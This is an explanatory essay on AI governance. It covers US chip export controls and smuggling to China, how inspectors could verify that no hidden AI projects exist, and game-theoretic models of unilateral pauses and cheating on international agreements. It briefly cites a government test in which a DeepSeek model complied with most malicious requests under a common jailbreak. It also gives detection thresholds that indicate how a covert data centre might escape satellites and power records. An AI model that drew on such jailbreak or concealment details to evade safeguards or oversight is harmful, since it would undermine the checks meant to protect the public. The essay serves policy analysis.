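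China cannot yet replace these imports. CSIS estimated China's domestic production at about 1.9 million Huawei chips over 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), which supports the controls, cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Huawei was reportedly testing its own lithography machine and hoped to use it for mass production by 2027.

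China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The 2026 estimates described earlier are about eight months (CAISI) and three months (Raschka). These estimates use different tests, so they do not form a reliable series, but they show no clear sign that the gap has grown since 2023. However, a month's lead now represents more progress than it used to. A seven-month lag was one doubling when the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every seven months, and it is almost two at METR's latest rate.

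If training compute at the frontier grows 5-fold a year, a developer with a third of the leader's compute is roughly eight months behind in compute. By the same reasoning, the smuggled chips gained China about three months at Epoch AI's median estimate, and between two and six months across its range. Even increasing a country's stock of chips by half through smuggling gains little time when everyone's compute is growing so fast. This calculation assumes that training runs grow in line with national stocks of chips, which may not be true. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips, and it thinks China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters used for the largest American runs at the time.

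Nobody can say how much of the lag the controls caused. American companies were already ahead in 2022 and have more money to spend, so Chinese companies might have trailed anyway. The controls were never complete. China kept buying slower chips, smuggling faster ones and renting others abroad, and it caused part of the H20 shortage by restricting imports. Chinese companies could also learn from American research and train on the output of American models, which would narrow the gap in models without narrowing the gap in chips. Some effects may not have appeared yet, because data centres take years to build and new chip factories often take longer.

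### A preserved lead or a spur to self-sufficiency

The prices Chinese buyers pay for smuggled chips are good evidence that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI found that these chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Few companies would pay that if they could easily buy enough chips legally or use Huawei's instead. Chinese executives also say that a shortage of compute holds them back, as DeepSeek's chief executive did in the remark quoted earlier.

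Supporters think the controls would do much more if they were tighter. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, foreign chip rentals and the copying of American models. It cites a study that found tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows 5-fold a year, an 11-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth, so the claim is plausible if compute determines the lag. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrain, and would benefit commercially from a larger lead.

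Critics say the controls push China to use chips more efficiently and to make its own. Huang has called them a failure that spurred Chinese competitors, though Nvidia loses sales because of them. CSIS expects China to concentrate its chips in a few large clusters, look for algorithms that need less compute and try other ways of making chips. Huawei developed its own phone operating system after American restrictions cut it off from Android, although CSIS thinks replacing chip-design software will be harder. CSIS also expects that a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough once training a single frontier model takes millions of chips.

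The evidence so far supports the critics' claim about efficiency more than their claim about production. DeepSeek needed far fewer chip-hours than Meta, as described earlier. But Anthropic points out that Beijing was already investing heavily in domestic chips before 2022, and Huawei's output is still small next to Nvidia's. If Huawei begins mass production with its own advanced lithography machines, the critics' case will become much stronger, and the controls will have gained a few years of delay but created a permanent rival supply of chips.

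### What carries over to a general limit

A general limit on AI development would probably be harder to evade through third countries than export controls are. Most of the chips in the two largest alleged schemes passed through companies in Southeast Asia that could lawfully own enormous numbers of them. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any such company in a member country would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would then look for any large unmonitored cluster, which is easier than working out which of many legal customers is secretly buying for China.

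Cooperation from the target country's government would make an even bigger difference. Selling chips that are under US export controls is legal in China, so sellers can advertise online and Chinese police have no reason to stop them. If China joined an agreement, its police and customs officers could help shut down that market. China would also have more reason to cooperate than it does now, because the present controls restrain Chinese companies but not American ones.

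But a general limit would have to meet a much higher standard. The export controls achieve their aim if they keep China some months behind, while a halt could fail if one country kept a large hidden stock of chips. At 40% of full speed, 660,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, some 17 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. These chips advanced China by only about three months because American companies kept expanding. If everyone else had stopped, the same chips could put their owner in the lead. Huawei's production would also matter more, because even 4% of Nvidia's current output would be a large amount if Nvidia stopped making AI chips.

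A general limit would also need steadier political support in Washington than export controls have had. Even though these controls were aimed at a rival, the administration restricted H20 exports and then permitted them within three months, and it later relaxed the rules on the H200. Apart from the brief use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, American AI companies have mostly been free to buy as many chips as they can afford. A law that took those chips away would cost them far more than lost sales in China, giving them a strong reason to lobby against it.

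## How hidden AI projects could be found

A state that gave up AI work would want evidence that others had done the same. Collecting this evidence is known as verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared data centres, which inspectors know about, from making sure that nobody is running undeclared ones. Inspectors could do the first task perfectly and still learn nothing about a project at an undeclared site.

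### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors could start by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately if they had access to the buildings (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so inspectors could ask the owner for a list of every job the chips ran, then rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. They would also add up the computing that the listed jobs needed and compare it with an estimate, from power meters or other sensors, of how much the chips actually did. If the chips did more than the listed jobs needed, the owner left some work off the list.

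The comparison is never exact, and small errors matter at large sites. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the work at a declared site with 100,000 H100s. If the chips run at 40% of full speed, the remaining 1% comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, enough for a training run at the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Baker and colleagues think that sensors outside the chips therefore suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared work. Security features inside the chips could give more precise records, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other side might have designed or altered.

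*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring every data cable into or out of an AI cluster. Devices on the cables would record hashes of the data, which are short fingerprints that stop matching if anyone changes the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data without revealing it. This would make it very hard for the owner to send the results of undeclared work out through the cables, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out.

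If other checks at a declared site do not give enough confidence, inspectors can switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this fallback makes declared sites manageable however little compute a violation takes. It would be expensive, because the owner would also lose the lawful uses of the chips. Inspectors cannot do this at hidden sites, which become harder to find as the compute needed for a violation falls.

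### Following the chips

A search for undeclared data centres could begin with sales records. Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. About 4.5 million remain, of which 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million with no known owner. That is a rough upper limit on the hidden stock, but it is about ten times the size of the 100,000-chip project considered earlier.

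A record of who bought a chip does not prove where the chip is now. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China. Other records sometimes reveal the buyers, though. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. A secret state programme would probably not leave such public records.

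Records are much more useful for future chips. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If tracking works, inspectors looking for hidden chips would mainly be looking for those sold before the agreement began.

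Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because a violator could divide its chips among several sites. Most data centres also have nothing to do with AI. They cite an estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power data centres used in 2024. Inspectors who searched every large site would therefore spend most of their time at unrelated ones, and might intrude on classified government computers.

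### Power and satellite images

Investigators could also look for hidden data centres by their power use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, close to the earlier figure of 140 megawatts, which includes cooling. A data centre also uses power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Utility records could reveal that pattern if the utility or its government cooperates.

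But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. A large, steady load tells investigators that a site deserves a closer look, not that it contains AI chips. It also becomes less distinctive as chips improve, because the power needed for a given amount of computing falls about 1.6-fold a year. Counting from Scher and Thiergart's estimate in November 2024, the newest chips in late 2029 would do the work of 100,000 H100s on

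130 / 1.6⁵ ≈ 12 megawatts

The result is similar for a real site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI projects an increase to 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. If Google keeps its existing chips, the new ones would need about 22 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another year of improvement in energy efficiency would reduce that to 14.

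A hidden project would benefit from this trend only if it could get new chips. If an agreement stopped the supply at the end of 2026, the best chips in hidden sites would still need about 50 megawatts for the same work in 2029, and H100s would still need 130. So effective chip tracking also keeps power records useful for longer.

Satellite images can reveal data centres without the cooperation of the country under suspicion. Data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, which at 10 megawatts is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four missed sites are weak evidence for an exact cut-off, and intelligence agencies may do better than a researcher with public images. But a 1-megawatt data centre uses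 the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, which makes it harder for anyone to identify.

The table shows what that means for a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips are H100s running at 40% of full speed and the owner has made no special effort to conceal them.

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of detection from satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
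| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1 month | Low |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9–10 months | Very low |

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the ban in a month. The amount of computing that fits within the 10-megawatt limit also grows each year. It is about 8,000 H100s today and would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents with the newest chips of late 2029. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to hide.

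Satellite images can correct a company's claims about construction, but they rarely show who is using the computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found that they disagreed. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it. It adds that many sites below 100 megawatts attract little attention and could together hold a significant amount of compute. The sites in Epoch AI's public catalogue, which covers only large ones, house about 15% of the world's AI chips.

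### Suppliers, intelligence and insiders

Builders of data centres need specialised cooling, power and networking equipment as well as chips. Inspectors could ask suppliers for their order books, and financial investigators could look for large payments with no obvious purpose. Unusual sites have fewer suppliers to watch. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the best chance to catch an undersea project would be before it was running, because few companies make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables. It also judges such a site so uneconomic that it would make sense only for an operator that cared more about concealment than cost. Supplier records are less useful for finding an ordinary-looking site, because its equipment may resemble what hospitals and offices buy.

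Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and break into computers without the permission of the government they are watching. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. They suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other, so a third country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and vice versa. That would work less well if both rivals wanted to cheat, or if one preferred to keep its findings secret.

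A secret project could also be reported by its own staff. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on the papers describing several large models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With 50 people, it would be 39%. If each person's chance were 0.1%, it would be only 25% even with 287 people. A state could probably reduce each person's chance of reporting well below that at a company by vetting and watching its staff, so a large team is little assurance that someone would report the project.

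Governments could encourage whistleblowing by offering rewards and protection. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone in an authoritarian country. A project that uses AI to do the research needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to work on hidden projects and to report them, but whoever controlled the weights could try to remove that behaviour.

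Inspectors who are allowed into a suspect building can settle doubts that no remote method can, because they can check for AI chips, question staff and examine records. However, they must first know which building to inspect. Scher takes as a model the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a government would allow one at its most secret site. A state that never joined such an agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors.

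### How much China might hide

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much computing power would escape all these methods. It assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before a deal, and that the United States competently carries out the policies in Plan A. It estimates with 80% confidence that, when the deal began, China could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

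The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That much computing power would require almost 2,000 megawatts at the efficiency of an H100, or about 190 megawatts with the newest chips of late 2029. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Even that smaller project, running at 40% of full speed, could perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, about 13 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

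American officials might have strong suspicions long before they had "unambiguous evidence". It is also unclear how far the median accounts for detection. One forecaster described the 1.5 million as "before accounting for detection", and a commenter pointed out that the range is for compute acquired without the United States getting clear proof. Both descriptions can be true if the project could acquire the chips quietly but might be discovered later, while running them.

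The assumption of competent enforcement seems optimistic given the record so far. At Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 4% of the world's stock, about three times the 1.4% at the top of the forecasters' range. Those chips went to many commercial buyers, so the Chinese government would have had to gather them up to use them for a single project. But the comparison suggests that 1.4% is not a safe upper limit unless chip tracking improves a lot before any deal.

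An early deal would help because there would be fewer chips to hide. If 0.1–1.4% of today's roughly 20 million chips went missing, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The same share of a later stock of 200 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. One of the forecasters also thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after AI had begun to speed up AI research.

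The forecasters' estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade depends mainly on how little compute it would have. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the plan assumes it will take about ten years for untrackable computing power to become a feasible route. In the branch where the secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, about half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research, so the project has a two-hundredth of the lawful research compute. By the formula used earlier for a fixed cap, if software efficiency improved 3-fold a year, the project would need about five years to do what the lawful sector's compute could have done at the start. At 1.5-fold a year, it would need about 13. So the estimate of a decade depends on governments slowing algorithmic progress as well as finding chips.

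Critics doubt that hidden projects could be found. One commenter asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The commenter assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of one H100. By that measure, a project with 1.5 million H100s could match more than a million brains, so it would have enough computing power but lack knowledge. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another participant replied to similar worries that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a breakthrough unlikely without far more chips. The forecasters say that members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain very uncertain.

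### Why research is harder to police than chips

Research is harder to monitor than chips. Chips have to come from a few factories and sit in a building with power, but a researcher can have an idea anywhere. Research is also harder to classify than chips, which fall into fairly clear categories. An inspector reading somebody's code would have to judge whether a new technique makes frontier AI more capable or only improves a medical model.

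The experiments are often too small to detect. Many need no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI systems that do research would be even harder to police, partly because whistleblower rewards would not tempt them.

A team that discovers a promising method still has to find out whether it works in a large model, and the largest clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on declared chips and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret project could then use its discoveries only on its own hidden chips.

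Scher (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for enforcing research restrictions, including some that prevent violations instead of detecting them.

- Eight are aimed at covert projects. They include whistleblower schemes, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to declared organisations with the skills to break the rules, such as today's AI companies. Inspectors could station auditors there, have AI systems review the code, or require researchers to register plans and submit results before publication.
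- Five concern the use of declared chips. Besides reviewing training runs, inspectors could screen what people ask AI models to do, or allow the chips to run only approved models.
- Three try to stop dangerous capabilities and knowledge from spreading. One example is a rule that no more than 5% of a model's training data may be computer code, so that it is less able to do AI research.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects, and both could start quickly because governments already know how to use them. Interviews and signed employee statements of compliance would also be easy to introduce, but a competent violator could have its staff sign false statements. Testing AI models for unexplained gains could reveal forbidden progress, but inspectors would need access to the models, which a secret project would not give them.

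The mechanisms for checking what chips are doing need much more work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a secure device for monitoring individual chips would take two to five years to design and introduce, and that chip location checks would take two to four. They assumed political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, and such will does not exist now. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now, so that they are available if the two governments later want an agreement.

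### The costs to privacy and secrecy

Some of these methods would give inspectors a great deal of power over people who have broken no rules. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure rooms where phones are banned. A government could use the same tools to suppress political opponents or research it dislikes, and Scher warns that even well-meaning officials could block harmless work by mistake.

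Improving lie detection involves a difficult trade-off between finding hidden projects and preventing abuse. Scher would sponsor research on it, because polygraphs are unreliable and better tests would make interviews much more informative. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, because they could so easily be abused. Their concern seems justified, since governments would find lie detectors useful for far more than AI. Chip-monitoring devices have fewer other uses, and monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than monitoring its developers.

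Checks could also expose secrets that states and companies want to protect. Rerunning a company's jobs could reveal its code, data or model weights, and an inspector looking for AI chips in a military data centre might see unrelated secrets. Cameras that show only whether chips have moved reveal much less than a rerun, but they are also less precise. Owners will therefore tend to resist the most precise checks most.

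Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to clusters of thousands of chips and using automated checks that report only whether a rule was broken. Interviewers could stick to an agreed list of questions. The size limit would leave small research projects alone, but it is hard to combine with the MIRI draft, which requires monitoring of anything above 16 H100-equivalents. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous work, inspectors would have to check smaller clusters, and more of them, and eventually perhaps consumer hardware. Each extension would make the agreement more intrusive. How much a state expects inspectors to see will also affect whether it tries to cheat.

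### What it means to find nothing

Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden project. They search thoroughly and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely such a search would be to find a project if one existed.

Imagine 100 such cases. In 20 of them a project exists, and a search that catches 90% of projects finds 18 and misses two. In the other 80 there is nothing to find. The search therefore comes up empty 82 times, and a project exists in two of those, or about 2.4%. If the search catches only half of all projects, it misses 10, and a project exists in 10 of the 90 cases where nothing turns up, or about 11%. In general, if p is the chance before the search and d is the share of real projects that it would catch, the chance that remains is

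p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A second search helps only if it could find projects that the first one missed. Two independent searches that each catch half of all projects would together catch three quarters, so if both found nothing, a 20% chance that a hidden project exists would fall to about 6%. A second set of satellite images would add less than an informant or a chip audit, because it has the same blind spots as the first set.

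Nobody knows the true detection rate, d, because agencies can count the projects they have found but not those they have missed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges the same gap in the nuclear record, though it gives reasons to think that few secrets have stayed hidden. The rate also depends on the project. 90% seems plausible for a state project with a million chips and hundreds of staff, but even 50% may be too high for one with a thousand chips and a dozen loyal researchers.

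### False alarms

The calculation also assumes that a search never reports a project that does not exist. Suppose a search detects 90% of real projects but also raises an alarm in 10% of cases where there is none. If officials started from a 20% chance that a project exists, an alarm would raise it to about 69%, so nearly a third of alarms would be false. If they started from 2%, an alarm would raise it only to about 16%.

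False alarms are even more common when investigators screen individual buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. If one of 1,000 such sites is hiding an AI project, and a screening method flags 90% of hidden projects and 1% of innocent sites, investigators will get about ten false leads for one real one. They could follow up that many, but the same method would wrongly flag 100 to 300 of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a site with 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

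Suspicion can also remain after a search finds nothing. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a huge military complex near the Chinese capital could accommodate an AI data centre. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a Chinese government with a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence. This is true, so finding nothing in public images should still reduce suspicion, but only slightly. Inspectors could settle the question by going inside, but China would be reluctant to open a military headquarters to them even if it had nothing to do with AI.

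## Restraint by one country and agreements between rivals

A government that cannot be sure its rivals have stopped developing AGI must decide whether to hold back anyway. The usual argument against holding back is that careful companies, and the countries that regulate them, would lose their lead to less careful ones.

### The case against going first

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Asked about it the next day, President Trump said the United States was ahead of China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Senator Ted Cruz had taken the same view in 2025, when he announced a Senate hearing on the AI race and said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not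 to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Amodei has made this argument too, telling Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He still opposes the United States pausing alone. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he wrote on December 6, 2026, that the country should pause only as part of a global move that included China.

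There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Those tests measured misuse, though, and a company whose models are worse at refusing malicious requests is not necessarily worse at keeping control of an AGI, which no company has shown it can do.

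The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that racing endangers the country that races. Abiri accepts that AI matters for national security but argues that dropping safety rules would improve it only if the rules slowed developers a lot, a temporary gain in speed produced a lasting lead, and being ahead without safeguards made a country safer.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained by cutting safety work would soon disappear. Companies also report that clear rules can speed up their work by reducing uncertainty. And a country that drops its safeguards exposes itself to AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons, and eventually to AGI that its own companies can't control.

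The last point is the strongest, because "Whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks control will be easy, and Trump has said that winning would itself help address the risks. Abiri's point about short leads is also an argument against one country stopping alone, because a rival that closes gaps within months would soon overtake it. Abiri is mainly defending measures such as testing models and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which delay developers far less than a halt would.

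### How much time a pause by one country buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the next developer would take around six months to reach the point where the leaders had stopped. If China joined the pause but there was no wider enforcement, this would take perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are based on how far behind the next developer is now. They do not measure how much later AGI would arrive, which also depends on how fast that developer could go on alone.

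Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both stages. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The wider the gap, the more there is to learn. If own research adds a units of capability a month and learning closes a share δ of the gap G, the follower's speed is

a + δG

Once the leader halts, the follower learns less each month as the gap closes, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If a and δ stay constant, it catches up after

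ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. For example, take a follower that is six units behind and moves one unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from learning and 0.2 from its own research. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and the follower needs about 12 months to catch a halted leader, not six.

The full model also lets compute grow and AI speed up research. Gan calibrates it to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. Gan calculated that, to match those figures, 81% of the follower's initial progress must be learned. Nobody has measured this share. In the simpler version of the model, a lag of four months would imply a share of 94%, and a lag of eight months would imply 58%.

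The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through it in 18 months. The table shows what Gan's equations imply for three followers, each six months behind, if the leader halts at the start and never resumes.

| How the follower makes progress | Time to catch the halted leader | Time to finish the takeoff period | Delay compared with the leader's 18 months |
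|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| Own research, with half the leader's compute | 6 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 81% learned from the leader at first | 12 months | 48 months | 30 months |

Scher and colleagues' six-month figure applies if the follower keeps pace entirely through its own research. Chinese developers probably also rely on American work, partly by training on the output of American models, so an American pause might delay AGI by well over six months. China would still build AGI first, which is what opponents of a pause worry about.

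A joint pause might also last longer than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues suggest. If the next country was two years behind and learned four fifths of what it knew from the leaders, it would need about four years to catch up, according to the simple formula. Growth in its compute would shorten that time, and chip controls would lengthen it.

### Speed limits that can raise the risk

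A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's model, it stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. The calibrated follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. Because progress rises only with the square root of research compute, the leader could match that speed by devoting less than 1% of its compute to making its models more capable, instead of the usual 50%. But its lead would then shrink almost to nothing, and it would have no time to respond to a surprise.

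Slowing at the wrong time can be worse than not slowing. Gan assumes that racing through the takeoff period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI, and that safety research gradually lowers the danger. The follower does less safety research and adds risk of its own. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe when the follower races and the leader adopts different rules.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries carry on to the end |
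|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for making AI more capable, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Full-speed development, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only models that are some months old | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would reduce its chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would reduce it to 68%. With a rival, both policies raise the total risk because they slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff period. The follower then nearly catches up just when AI is most dangerous, having done less safety research. A steady limit on research compute works much better because it spreads the delay out. A law that tightened as AI became more powerful could therefore backfire if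 it bound only one country.

Most of the benefit of a pause by one country depends on the assumption, used in the first column of results, that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. If both countries carry on to the end, the 12-month pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Gan uses 75% as the high end of a range, so the probabilities shouldn't be read as estimates of the real danger. The comparison still shows that a careful leader gains little if a careless follower eventually builds the same thing and nobody stops it.

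The leader can gain time by making it harder for the follower to catch up. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learned from the leader, the leader could pause for up to about 15 months, rather than 12, and stay ahead, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as hardware controls might, would extend the longest such pause to only about 13 months and reduce the risk to 24%. These risk figures assume that whoever finishes first ends the danger.

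### When cheating pays

If both countries agree to stop, neither loses ground to the other, but each could gain by carrying on in secret. Suppose a country that cheats without being caught gains G compared with keeping the agreement, and loses L if it is caught. If its chance of being caught is d, cheating has a negative expected value when

(1 − d)G < dL

which is the same as

d > G/(G + L)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of catching a cheat. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than 90%, the figure used earlier for a search that might plausibly find a large state project.

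Suppose a government believes that being first to AGI would secure its power for good, and values that at 999 times what it would lose if caught. To deter it, inspectors would have to catch more than 99.9% of secret projects. No method described so far comes close, so inspections alone will not work against such a government, and sanctions severe enough to make up the difference may not exist.

However, the gain G depends heavily on what the government believes about AGI. If its leaders thought a rushed AGI would probably escape their control, G could be zero or negative, and they would have no reason to cheat even if they could do so undetected. Better evidence about the danger could therefore strengthen an agreement as much as better inspections.

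Here d is the chance that a country is caught while other countries can still do something about it, a period called the response window. A country that finishes its AGI the week before inspectors arrive already has what it wanted, so being caught then doesn't count towards d.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan models the temptation to cheat and the response window as one game between two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats without being stopped, it gets 3.2 and the country that keeps pausing gets 0.6. Compared with both pausing, successful cheating gains the cheat 0.7. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both race, so the cheat loses 1.5. By the inequality above, inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time.

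Monitoring catches violations at random, at some average rate per month, and a higher rate costs more. The shorter the response window, the higher the rate has to be. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause and would not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the necessary monitoring exceeds that limit if the window is shorter than 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch the halted leader. Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power, and the window shrinks even if nobody cheats. It falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. At month 18.9 it drops below the 6.9-month minimum, after which both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

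Gan tries several changes to this base case, in which the planned pause lasts 36 months.

| Change to the base case | Last month in which the agreement could hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart after finding a cheat | 10.9 |
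| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Fails from the start |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost to the end of the planned pause. By month 31.8, a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader was due to restart. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous and so more valuable to both countries. More evenly matched rivals each have less time to respond, and whether they can begin an agreement at all may depend on cheaper monitoring. For the two countries with equal compute, for example, halving the cost would make an agreement possible at the start.

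Even while the agreement holds, it is not very secure. In this game, a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating worse on average than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Racing also remains a stable outcome, because if each government expects the other to cheat, both will, even after signing.

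### The assumptions behind Gan's dates

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the price of monitoring for illustration, and says there is no evidence of how much countries value survival or control. The dates are therefore much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The more useful result is that an agreement can weaken while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

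That result depends on compute growing during the pause. If an agreement also froze the stock of chips, the window in Gan's model would stay at 12 months and the base case would hold for the whole pause. This supports Forethought's objection to letting compute grow under Plan A. In reality, secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten the window, as they weaken any fixed cap.

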